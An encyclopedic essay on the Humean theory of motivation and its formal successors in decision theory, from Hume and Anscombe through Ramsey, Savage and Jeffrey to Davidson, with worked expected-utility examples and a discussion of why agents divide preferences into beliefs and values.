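# The Humean Theory of Motivation and the Design of Agents with a Utility Function and a World Model

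## Belief, desire and direction of fit, from Hume to Anscombe (1739–1957)

The Humean theory of motivation is the view that no belief, on any subject, moves a person to act without a separate desire. An action requires both a desire, which sets an end, and a belief about how to reach that end. The theory is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason by itself never produces an action. Twentieth-century decision theorists represented beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities. Artificial intelligence researchers later designed machines with the same division, using one component to predict what will happen and another to score it.

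Humeans and their opponents disagree about whether someone could know everything about what is good and be unmoved by it. Such a person might correctly judge whether any act is kind or cruel, yet feel no pull towards kind acts. Humeans think this person is possible and need not have made any mistake of fact or logic. Their opponents think that anyone who really saw what was good would be moved at least a little, so the indifferent person must be missing something.

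Hume's opponents were the moral rationalists, including Ralph Cudworth, Samuel Clarke and John Balguy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Clarke thought that morality consists in "necessary and eternal" relations, and that saving an innocent life is reasonable in itself. Hume replied in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that proving that these relations exist would not be enough: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Hume thought the rationalist would also have to prove that the relations necessarily influence every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ in other ways, and that nobody could prove this.

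### Hume's two arguments

Hume laid the groundwork earlier in the *Treatise*, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He divided reasoning into demonstration, which deals with abstract relations, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning, which finds causes and effects in experience. Demonstration alone does not motivate anyone to act. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt.

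Causal reasoning is more closely connected to action, but Hume argued that it does not motivate us by itself. When we expect pleasure or pain from a thing, we feel drawn to it or averse to it. That feeling then extends to whatever we learn, by reasoning, would bring the thing about. Reasoning therefore directs the impulse to act, but the prospect of pleasure or pain produces it. If we cared about neither a cause nor its effect, learning that one produces the other would not move us to act.

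From this Hume famously concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." He argued that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, so if reasoning supplies no impulse, it can no more restrain a passion than start an action. The old picture of reason at war with passion is therefore mistaken. Hume thought that when people seem to master a passion by reason, a calmer passion, such as benevolence or the love of life, is restraining it. They mistake the calmer passion for reason because it stirs so little feeling.

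His other argument is that passions, unlike beliefs, cannot be false. Beliefs, for Hume, are copies of things, and a belief is false when it doesn't match the thing it copies. A passion is an "original existence" and copies nothing, so no truth can contradict it. When I am angry, I don't refer to some further object, any more than I do when I am thirsty or more than five feet tall. Hume concluded that it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He allowed that we loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, but insisted that the fault is always in the judgement. For example, I may long for a fruit because I think it delicious, and stop longing for it when you convince me that it isn't.

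Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin point out that these arguments support two different conclusions, which Hume tended to conflate. The first is that reasoning cannot counteract a passion, and the second is that it cannot show a passion to be irrational. A philosopher could accept the first but reject the second, and think that the wish to destroy the world is irrational while admitting that no proof of this would stop a person who had it.

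Neither argument would persuade a determined rationalist. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, objects that the premises beg the question. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning, meaning reasoning that ends in a decision or a desire, will regard it as a third kind, alongside mathematical and causal reasoning. They may also hold that a state of mind can both represent the world and guide action, as emotions seem to.

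Hume's premise that passions represent nothing has held up least well. Even thirst seems to be about something, namely drink. Most theorists now think a desire is for some possible state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. There is a fact about whether she would be satisfied by drinking a cup soon, drinking one someday, or owning a cup she never drinks, so her desire has a content. Later Humeans therefore needed another way to distinguish desires from beliefs.

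Both arguments draw on a more general doctrine that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. *Of the inference from the impression to the idea* holds that no object, considered in itself, implies the existence of any other. The *Appendix* to the *Treatise* extends this to everything in the mind: all perceptions are distinct and can exist separately without contradiction. Hume kept this view even though he admitted that he could not explain what then unites the perceptions in a mind. He applied it even to love. We want the people we love to be happy, but in *Of benevolence and anger* Hume saw no contradiction in nature having made us want their misery instead. If even love can exist without goodwill, it is hard to see why a belief that an act is good must come with a desire to do it.

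But if only experience can show what causes what, nobody can rule out in advance that some belief produces a motive by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* raises this difficulty. Hume himself wrote in *Of the influence of belief* that the ideas of pleasures and pains we believe in affect the will in much the same way as those we feel, but less strongly.

Some interpreters conclude that Hume thought beliefs about pleasure and pain could produce desires, a view Humeans reject. Radcliffe (2012), in *The inertness of reason and Hume's legacy*, argues from Hume's later works that the Humeans interpret him correctly. Millgram sees another difference between Hume and many Humeans, who think it irrational to will an end and refuse the means. On his reading, Hume did not count even that as a failure of reason.

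### Three claims under one name

Whatever Hume himself believed, people who use his name tend to run three claims together.

The most familiar Humean claim is that action requires a desire. *A treatise of humean nature* defends a version in which the only mental states necessary for action are a desire and a suitable means-end belief. This doesn't settle the opening question of whether someone could know the good and be indifferent to it. If believing an act to be good necessarily came with a desire to do it, every action would still require a desire, but such indifference would be impossible.

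The indifferent knower is possible if beliefs and desires are distinct, so that any belief can occur with any desire. This claim applies only to basic desires, which are desires for things wanted for their own sake. A desire for a means depends on a belief. For example, I lose my wish to walk to the market when I learn that it has sold out of the fruit I wanted. The claim is also only about what is possible, so it could still be true even if every human being who has ever judged an act good has also wanted to do it.

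Finally, Humeans commonly hold that reasoning cannot create a basic desire. If I want to be warm and learn that a fire would warm me, I may come to want a fire, but my reasoning started from a desire. I could not have reasoned from facts alone to wanting anything. Desires can still change in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Timothy Schroeder's proposal that we acquire some of them by association, without inference. An infant wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, its mother's presence repeatedly comes before both, and in time the infant wants its mother there for her own sake. Michael Smith, a leading modern defender of the Humean theory, disagrees with Hume about reasoning. He thinks that a person who believes she would want something if she were rational will tend to acquire a basic desire for it. This is hard to check, because such a person may only be acting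 on an older desire to be rational.

All three claims concern what moves people, not what they ought to do. A motivating reason moves an agent to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. In Hume's fruit example, I reach for the fruit because I want something delicious and believe the fruit is delicious. That desire and belief together are my motivating reason. If the fruit is in fact foul, my desire for something delicious gives me no normative reason to eat it.

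A separate doctrine, also called Humean, is that normative reasons depend on desires, so I have reason to drink hot chocolate, or to help a stranger, only because of something I want. One can reject this doctrine and keep the whole Humean theory of motivation. A torturer might have reason to stop, regardless of what he wants, and still not stop until he wants to. Bernard Williams tried to connect the two doctrines with an argument that is not part of the theory of motivation. He argued that anyone who has a reason must be able to act on it, and that only a desire guarantees this.

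### The shopper and the detective

Humeans replaced the idea that passions copy nothing with one drawn from an example in *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither of them makes a mistake, the two lists end up the same, so the difference in the lists' roles shows only when something goes wrong.

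Suppose the shopper has butter on his list but margarine in his basket. His mistake is in what he did, and he can correct it by going back to the shop but not by changing the list. If the detective recording his purchases has written "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective can correct it by changing the word. Frost (2012) takes Anscombe's distinction to be one between mistakes in performance and mistakes in judgment. The name "direction of fit" came later. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains, Anscombe was comparing practical thought, the kind of knowledge people have of what they are intentionally doing, with an onlooker's knowledge, so desire was not quite her topic.

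Later philosophers applied this contrast to beliefs, which should match the world, and desires, which the world should be made to match. This improves considerably on Hume's account because a belief and a desire can now have the same content, just as the two lists can contain the same words. Nora's desire that she drink tea and her belief that she is drinking tea concern the same state of affairs. If there is no tea in her cup, she should give up the belief, but she can act on the desire by pouring some.

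Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, call direction of fit the most influential modern version of Hume's thought but doubt that it explains anything. If "should" states a rule, they argue, the rule is that we ought to hold a belief only if it is true, while a desire may be in order even if it is unsatisfied. But this assumes that beliefs can be true and that desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference to be explained. They also reject Smith's account, which avoids rules and defines each state by how it tends to respond to a contrary perception, and they conclude that direction of fit may be no more than a metaphor. They still think that beliefs and desires differ, but expect the difference to lie in the many roles the states play in thought and action, which seems the more sensible place to look.

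Even if direction of fit is taken literally, it would prove less than some Humeans have wanted. *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019) sets out the usual inference: desires can motivate because the world is to fit them, beliefs cannot have this feature, so beliefs cannot motivate. The second premise is the weak point, because Anscombe's example distinguishes two jobs, and it takes a further argument to show that one state could never do both. My conviction that I ought to visit my sister might have to fit the facts about what I ought to do and also motivate me to go.

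### An agent in two parts

The Humean picture becomes exact in the utility-plus-world-model agent, which predicts outcomes with one component, scores them with another and picks the action with the highest expected score. The predictions are credences, degrees of belief written as probabilities between 0 and 1. The scores are utilities, numbers for how strongly the agent prefers each outcome. For an action *a*, the expected utility is

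EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the agent's credence that outcome *o* will follow if it does *a*, U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. It is an average of the utilities, weighted by how likely the agent takes each outcome to be.

An agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of 8 in any weather. Leaving it behind has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. If the chance of rain is 0.3, leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent carries it. The table adds two ways the agent might change its decision.

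| Chance of rain | Utility of carrying | Expected utility of leaving | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 7 | Carries it |
| 0.1 | 8 | 9 | Leaves it |
| 0.3 | 6 | 7 | Leaves it |

In the middle row the agent has seen a better forecast. In the bottom row the forecast is the same, but the agent has come to dislike carrying umbrellas. Its behaviour changes in the same way in both cases. If *p* is the chance of rain and *c* the utility of carrying the umbrella, the agent leaves it behind whenever 10(1 − *p*) is greater than *c*, so a fall in either number can change its choice. An observer can't tell from that choice alone which number fell, but might be able to from another choice, such as one involving a ticket that adds 10 to the agent's utility if it rains and nothing otherwise. The ticket is worth 1 to an agent that puts the chance of rain at 0.1, and 3 to an agent that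 puts it at 0.3. Frank Ramsey had shown in 1926 how to measure beliefs systematically through choices of this kind.

All three Humean claims hold of this agent by construction. If every outcome has the same utility, every action has the same expected utility, whatever the credences, which is Hume's point about causes and effects that are indifferent to us. Any set of credences can be combined with any set of utilities. When the agent learns something, it revises P and leaves U unchanged. None of this is evidence about human minds, because the formula separates credences from utilities by design, but it does show that such an agent is coherent.

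Now suppose that the umbrella belongs to a neighbour who will be soaked without it, and that the agent comes to know, with credence 1, that taking it is wrong. If its utilities depend only on the weather and the umbrella, the expected utility is still 8 for taking it and 7 for leaving it, so the agent takes it. More moral knowledge will not change this, because when the chance of rain is 0.3 the agent will leave the umbrella only if the utility of carrying it drops below 7, and learning about right and wrong does not lower that utility. A rationalist can reply that the agent has only learned to apply the word "wrong" and has not grasped what makes the act wrong. A Humean will then ask what it has failed to grasp, given that it correctly predicts everything that will happen, including that the neighbour will be soaked.

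## How belief and desire became probability and utility (1926–1965)

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out how to measure beliefs and desires in "Truth and Probability", an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. He argued against the economist John Maynard Keynes's view that probability is a logical relation between propositions. Ramsey could not perceive any such relations, and he suspected that nobody else could either, since people agree so little about them. He wanted probability theory to be a logic of partial belief, so he needed a way to measure how strongly a person believes something.

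Ramsey measured a belief by how far a person would act on it. He rejected measuring it by the strength of a feeling, because we have hardly any feeling about the things we take for granted. His method needed a theory of action, and he chose one close to Hume's, in which people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they desire, so their desires and opinions completely determine what they do. Ramsey admitted that this theory was "universally discarded", but he thought it roughly true of deliberate choices. He compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although physicists know it to be false. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* (Suppes, 2006) identifies Ramsey's theory with the belief-desire model that later philosophers popularised. Ramsey also stressed that he used "good" and "bad" only for what a person desires or is averse to, with no ethical meaning.

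### Ramsey's method

One of Ramsey's examples is about a traveller at a crossroads. He thinks he knows the right road, but he could cross a field to ask someone. Suppose that the right road is worth 10 to him and the wrong road 0. If his credence that he has picked the right road is *p*, setting off without asking has an expected value of 10*p*. If he asks, he will certainly take the right road, but asking costs him some trouble, *c*, so it is worth 10 − *c*. The most trouble he would take is the amount that makes these equal, which gives

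*p* = 1 − *c*/10

If he would give up at most 2 to ask, his credence is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

This works only if we already know what the roads are worth to him. If the right road were worth 4 and he would still give up at most 2, his credence would be 0.5. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, describes the general problem as separating what beliefs and desires each contribute to a choice. Ramsey solved this by finding one credence he could identify without knowing how much the person wanted anything.

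He started with a proposition whose truth makes no difference to the person in itself, which he called ethically neutral. Bradley's example is a dust storm on Mars, but a coin landing heads is easier to use. Suppose a woman would rather spend the weekend at the sea than at home. We offer her two gambles. One gives her the sea if the coin lands heads and home if it lands tails, and the other reverses the prizes. If she is indifferent between them, then

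*p* × U(sea) + (1 − *p*) × U(home) = *p* × U(home) + (1 − *p*) × U(sea)

where *p* is her credence in heads. Since she values the two weekends differently, this can only be true if *p* is 1/2. We now know one of her credences, without knowing how much more she wants to go to the sea.

Ramsey then used such a proposition to compare differences in value. If the woman is indifferent between tossing the coin for *W* or *Z* and tossing it for *X* or *Y*, the probabilities of one half cancel and U(*W*) + U(*Z*) = U(*X*) + U(*Y*). Rearranging gives U(*W*) − U(*X*) = U(*Y*) − U(*Z*), so the step from *X* to *W* is as large as the step from *Z* to *Y*. Comparisons like this are enough to build a scale. Let the sea be worth 1 and home 0. If she likes a trip to the mountains exactly as much as a toss between the sea and home, the mountains are worth 0.5. If she likes a day at a museum as much as a toss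 between the mountains and home, the museum is worth 0.25. We can keep halving the intervals until the scale is as fine as we need.

With this scale we can measure any other credence. Suppose we want to know how confident she is that the village church is older than 1500. We offer her the sea if it is and home if it isn't. If she finds this offer exactly as good as a certain day at the museum, her credence is 0.25. More generally, if she is indifferent between having *Z* for certain and a gamble that yields *X* if *P* is true and *Y* if it is false, then

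credence in *P* = (U(*Z*) − U(*Y*)) / (U(*X*) − U(*Y*))

For example, if the traveller at the crossroads would give up at most 2 to ask the way, then setting off without asking is worth the same to him as a certain 8, and his degree of belief that he has chosen the right road is (8 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.8.

Philosophers have doubted whether any proposition is ethically neutral, because even a coin toss matters to someone who stands to gain from it. Bradley therefore requires only that the proposition make no difference to how the person ranks other propositions. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott (2017) says there are good reasons to believe that no such propositions exist, and proves Ramsey-style theorems without them. Ramsey had also imagined an experimenter who convinces the subject that he has "the power of the Almighty" to bring about whatever she chooses. The philosopher Richard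 Jeffrey objected that believing this would surely change many of her other beliefs. Bradley suggests asking her instead to choose as if the options were available.

Ramsey's method assumes that people maximise expected utility. Bradley defends this assumption on the grounds that measurement always relies on some theory of the thing measured, but he concedes that it weakens Ramsey's case for treating probability theory as the logic of partial belief. Suppes is less satisfied, and points out that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell knew electric currents only by their effects and regarded this as a gap in his knowledge. Suppes thinks Ramsey should have regarded beliefs in the same way, as causes whose nature was still unknown.

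### Lotteries, eggs and umbrellas

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from axioms about preferences between lotteries, which yield prizes with stated probabilities. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, they took these probabilities to be objective, so their theorem provides a measure of desire but not of belief.

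The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out four axioms about an agent's preferences over lotteries. Completeness means that she can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if she finds *B* at least as good as *A*, and *C* at least as good as *B*, then she finds *C* at least as good as *A*. Continuity means that if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. Independence means that if *B* is at least as good as *A*, then a chance of *B* is at least as good as the same chance of *A* when the rest of the lottery is the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if she can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

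Many people violate Independence. The French economist Maurice Allais constructed an example in the early 1950s. In a version with a hundred tickets, people choose between a certain $2,400 and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many prefer the certain sum. They then choose between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets in each paying nothing. Many now prefer the lottery with the larger prize. The only change is that 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under either option now pay nothing under either. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.01 × U($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

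In everyday life nobody tells us the chances. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences. He separated states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, from consequences, which she cares about. An act assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet, and you are finishing it and must decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten.

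| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Savage gave each of Hume's two kinds of mental state its own kind of object. In his decision table, an agent has beliefs about the columns, which are states of the world, and desires about the entries, which are consequences. Savage suggested calling consequences "states of the person" to distinguish them from states of the world. He proved that if an agent's preferences between acts obey his axioms, there is a unique probability function for states and a utility function for consequences, unique except for its zero and unit, such that the agent prefers whichever act has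 the higher expected utility.

The probabilities come from bets. Suppose a man is holding a brown egg and a white egg, and we want to know which he thinks is more likely to be good. Savage would let him choose one and pay him a dollar if that egg turns out to be good. If he chooses the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good. Savage added that we should give him two good eggs in exchange for his own whatever happens, because otherwise he might have other reasons for caring which egg was good. The exchange serves the same purpose as Ramsey's ethical neutrality.

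For the bet to reveal his beliefs, however, the dollar must be worth the same to him whichever egg is good. Savage therefore assumed that a person ranks consequences in the same order in every state. He raised an apparent counterexample. Before a picnic, a person can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic would not be near water. Savage replied that the real consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while one's friends swim. He did not count owning the racket as a consequence.

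One problem with this reply is that Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if one consequence is drinking lemonade in hot weather, there must be an act that yields it when the weather is cold. Nobody could perform such an act, and it is hard to see why a rational person should have any preference about it.

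There is also a deeper problem that no description of the consequences will solve. Savage's axiom fixes only the order of consequences within each state. To get unique probabilities, we must also assume that each consequence has the same utility, on the same scale, in every state. In the umbrella decision, suppose Ann puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and Bob puts it at 0.5. Bob's utilities are 1.4 times Ann's when it is dry and 0.6 times hers when it rains.

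| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Utility of carrying it, if dry | 8 | 11.2 |
| Utility of carrying it, if it rains | 8 | 4.8 |
| Utility of leaving it, if dry | 10 | 14 |
| Utility of leaving it, if it rains | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of carrying it | 8 | 8 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 7 | 7 |

Ann and Bob will agree about every other act too, because the differences in their utilities exactly cancel the differences in their credences. Suppose a ticket pays out a prize if it rains. If the prize adds 10 to Ann's utility in the rain, it adds 6 to Bob's, so the ticket is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her and 0.5 × 6 = 3 to him. We can infer someone's credence from how much they value the ticket only if we already know how much they value the prize when it rains.

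Bob's attitude is plausible, since someone might well care less about money in states where she is seriously ill. The economist Edi Karni, in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, generalises the point. We can multiply each state's probability by any positive number, rescale the results to add up to 1, and adjust the utilities in each state to compensate. Infinitely many probability functions therefore fit the same preferences. Karni concludes that even if a person's beliefs are probabilities, we cannot test whether they are the probabilities Savage's theorem assigns to her. Savage's division of preferences into a probability function and a utility function depends on a convention about how to measure utility, which the preferences themselves do not support.

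### Jeffrey's single set of propositions

Jeffrey gave up the division between states and consequences in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, belief and desire are both attitudes to propositions. A person can judge how likely it is to rain tomorrow and also how much they would welcome it. This fits the modern view that a desire and a belief can have the same content. Lewis later used the theory to argue that desires cannot be beliefs about the good.

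Jeffrey called the value of a proposition its desirability. It is an average of the desirabilities of the different ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true:

D(*X*) = Σ P(*X*ᵢ | *X*) × D(*X*ᵢ)

Here *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on are incompatible possibilities that together make up *X*. The desirability of having a picnic, for example, is an average of the desirabilities of a dry picnic and a wet one.

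In Jeffrey's theory, acts are propositions too, so an agent evaluates taking an umbrella as she would any other piece of news. This makes many decisions easier to describe, though it can seem as if she were observing herself from outside. Savage's theory requires that the probabilities of the states not depend on the act. A smoker deciding whether to quit therefore cannot treat the length of his life as a state, because smoking affects it. He would need to use something like his body's propensity to react to smoke. In Jeffrey's theory, he can ask how long he is likely to live if he quits.

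The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in the 1960s. Its distinctive axiom, Averaging, is that if two propositions are incompatible, the proposition that one or the other is true must rank neither above both nor below both. Jeffrey admitted that another axiom, Impartiality, "is there because we need it". It is used to compare probabilities. If I like *p* and *q* equally, and like *r* better than either, then I should be indifferent between "*p* or *r*" and "*q* or *r*" only if I think *p* and *q* equally likely.

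But these axioms do not determine a unique pair of functions. Suppose Clara and Daniel both hope for sun tomorrow, and let *A* be the proposition that it will be sunny.

| | Clara | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in *A* | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Desirability of *A* | 1 | 2/3 |
| Desirability of not-*A* | −1 | −2 |
| Average over both | 0 | 0 |

Clara thinks a sunny day and a dull one equally likely, while Daniel is fairly confident of sun and dreads a dull day more. Yet they can have exactly the same preferences, about the weather and about everything else. If P(*X*) and D(*X*) are Clara's credence and desirability for any proposition *X*, let Daniel's be

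P′(*X*) = P(*X*) × (1 + D(*X*)/2)

D′(*X*) = D(*X*) / (1 + D(*X*)/2)

Substituting Clara's numbers for *A* and not-*A* gives Daniel's column. As long as 1 + D(*X*)/2 is positive, a higher D(*X*) means a higher D′(*X*), so Clara and Daniel rank all propositions in the same order. Daniel's credences are also coherent. P′(*X*) is P(*X*) plus half of P(*X*) × D(*X*), and both terms add up over incompatible propositions, so P′(*X*) does too.

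The general transformation is

P′(*X*) = P(*X*) × (*c*D(*X*) + *d*)

D′(*X*) = (*a*D(*X*) + *b*) / (*c*D(*X*) + *d*)

where *ad* − *bc* is positive, *c*D(*X*) + *d* is positive for every proposition *X* that the agent thinks possible, and *c*D(*T*) + *d* equals 1 for the proposition *T* that is true whatever happens. In Daniel's case *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1/2 and *d* = 1.

This can leave Clara's credences largely undetermined. Suppose that nothing has a desirability above 1 or below −1 for her. If we keep the other constants as they are, *c* can take any value between −1 and 1, and the transformed credence in a sunny day is 0.5 × (1 + *c*). Her preferences are therefore compatible with every credence in sun except 0 and 1. If desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, *c* would have to be 0, because any other value would give some proposition a negative probability. Her preferences would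 then fix her credences.

Philosophers have found other ways to make the probabilities unique, but all of them add something to Jeffrey's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James Joyce's suggestion that we also use the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more likely. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves a theorem of this type, starting from both preference and comparative confidence. Bradley adds conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, we will go to the museum", which brings back something close to Ramsey's gambles.

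Economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. One of the main reasons may be that, in this theory, a person's preferences do not determine a unique set of beliefs, and many economists distrust claims about beliefs that preferences cannot establish. Joyce thinks the theory is right on this point, because reasonable conditions on preferences should not be enough to determine what someone believes. A Humean has good reason to agree with him. If belief and desire are separate states that together produce a preference, we have no reason to expect that we could always recover both from the preference.

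### What the theorems prove

Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, describes philosophers' interest in the subject as a convergence of two questions: how one ought to act, and what actions reveal about the actor's mental states. Savage was mainly interested in how to act. He used his axioms "to police my own decisions for consistency", and thought them "crude and shallow" as predictions of how people behave. Ramsey was trying to measure mental states he already took people to have.

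A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, some probability function and utility function describe them. It does not show that the agent has internal states that correspond to these functions. A machine could contain only a list of every pair of options it could ever face, with one option in each pair marked as its choice. If the marks are consistent enough, the machine's choices will satisfy Savage's axioms, and his theorem will supply credences and utilities for it, even though no part of the machine predicts anything or scores outcomes.

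The same applies to arguments that an agent who violates the axioms can end up with a sure loss. The AI safety researcher Jesse Clifton and a co-author point out that these arguments only show that we must be able to model the agent's behaviour as if it had credences and utilities. The agent does not have to calculate with them, and they may have nothing to do with the beliefs it consciously endorses. For example, someone with only vague credences can use them to rule out some plans and then pick one of the rest. With a suitable rule for doing this, she will still avoid sure losses.

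One could reply that having a belief is just being disposed to choose in the right way. Elliott finds an early form of this view in Ramsey, who called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, namely the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. On this reading, the theorem describes the causal role that a credence plays. But Ann and Bob make all the same choices, as do Clara and Daniel. If their credences really differ, the difference must lie in something besides their choices, such as how they arrived at their credences or what would surprise them. If nothing else distinguishes them, it is hard to see what it would mean for Ann to think rain less likely than Bob does.

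The theorems support a modest part of the Humean picture, since they show that a division into probability and utility can describe a very wide range of behaviour. They don't refute the view that a single mental state serves as both belief and desire, because someone who holds that view can accept every theorem and say that probability and utility are our way of describing that one state.

### Why divide preferences at all?

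In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a 2009 post on the LessWrong forum, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why human preferences should divide into beliefs and values. He pointed out that we treat beliefs as right or wrong much more readily than we do values. His example was the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by correcting people's false beliefs while treating their values with much more respect. If the line between beliefs and values is arbitrary, so is the choice of what the AI should correct.

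If Clara and Daniel both revise their credences on the same evidence by the usual rule of probability theory, they will continue to have the same preferences. But their preferences can diverge if someone who knows that the true chance of sun is 0.5 overwrites their credences with that number and leaves their desirabilities alone. Nothing changes for Clara. For Daniel, the average over both kinds of weather falls from 0 to 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2/3. He may now prefer some guaranteed outcome that he used to rank just below taking his chances with the weather, while Clara still ranks it below.

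Dai also asked why our preferences satisfy Independence even approximately. He was not convinced by the argument that people who violate it will accept a series of trades that drains their money. He thought this generally requires circular preferences, and preferences can violate Independence without being circular. One commenter denied that human preferences have the structure Dai wanted to explain, and people's choices between Allais's lotteries give that answer some support.

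The other part of the question was why we should use a probability and a utility, given a point that Vladimir Nesov had made earlier: two probability functions will do just as well. Clara's example shows how this works. Add 2 to her desirabilities and halve them, which makes no difference to her preferences, and they become 1.5 for a sunny day and 0.5 for a dull one. Multiply each by her credence of 0.5, and the products are 0.75 and 0.25. They add up to 1, so they form a second probability function, Q. The value of any proposition is then just the ratio

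Q(*X*) / P(*X*)

We can also mix some of Q into P without changing the order of these ratios, so we have no special reason to say that P, rather than the mixture, represents Clara's beliefs. The Q we constructed from her desires is also the probability function that represents Daniel's beliefs.

Nesov thought the choice of representation was not very interesting, because it makes no difference to behaviour. Dai replied that the choice does matter to Yudkowsky's proposal, so if it really is unimportant, that seems to be an argument against the proposal.

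Dai's own tentative answer was that separating probability from utility saves computation. An agent that stores two probability functions must update both when it learns something, whereas an agent with a probability and a utility only has to update the probability. This is a reason to keep values in a function that does not change with the evidence, but it doesn't determine which probability and utility to use, because Clara and Daniel would both avoid the second update. On that question, Dai suggested that people who start from similar credences and differ mainly in their utilities can share conclusions without passing on all the evidence. For example, someone who has studied the sky can tell her neighbours that it will probably rain, and they can use this even if they want different weather. Evolution might therefore have favoured minds that divide their preferences in this way.

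Another commenter argued that a machine that has to infer, plan and reason about what would happen if things were different works better if its beliefs are separate from its values. The same prediction of rain can help someone who wants to stay dry and someone who wants to water a garden. On this view, sea slugs and robot vacuum cleaners lack this separation because its benefits would not justify the extra complexity, while humans have it to some degree. This answer seems stronger than the others because it explains why an agent would have two components, not merely why an observer would describe it with two functions. It would also explain why nobody builds the machine with the list, which would need a new entry for every new situation.

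Others doubted that real minds separate beliefs from desires so neatly. One commenter described a dog that barks, gets jabbed with a hot poker and afterwards barks less. Perhaps it now believes that barking leads to pain, which it dislikes as much as before, or perhaps it has come to like barking less. The commenter thought it more likely that the experience had just weakened the connections in the dog's brain that lead to barking, in which case there may be no fact about whether a belief or a value changed. One could test this by letting the dog see someone take the poker away for good. If it was barking less because it expected the poker, it should soon bark more again, but if it had come to like barking less, it should stay quieter until something trained it to bark.

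## Besires, reasons and Michael Smith's defence of the Humean theory (1963 to the present)

We can describe a person's choices with probabilities and utilities without settling whether beliefs and desires produce those choices. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that they do. His essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gave the Humean view its standard modern form.

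Davidson thought that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that the action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason and held that it causes the action. In his example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. He turns on the light, lights up the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson regarded this as one action with four descriptions. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, so a reason explains an action only under some of its descriptions.

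Many philosophers at the time, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, denied that reasons are causes. They thought we explain an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. For example, we understand why a driver raises his arm when we learn that he is signalling. Davidson agreed that reasons make actions intelligible in this way, but he pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The driver might know that he ought to signal and yet raise his arm to wave to a friend. Both reasons fit what he did, and Davidson thought the driver acted on whichever one caused him to raise his arm. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with demolishing the earlier consensus so thoroughly that philosophers now often regard the causal view as obvious.

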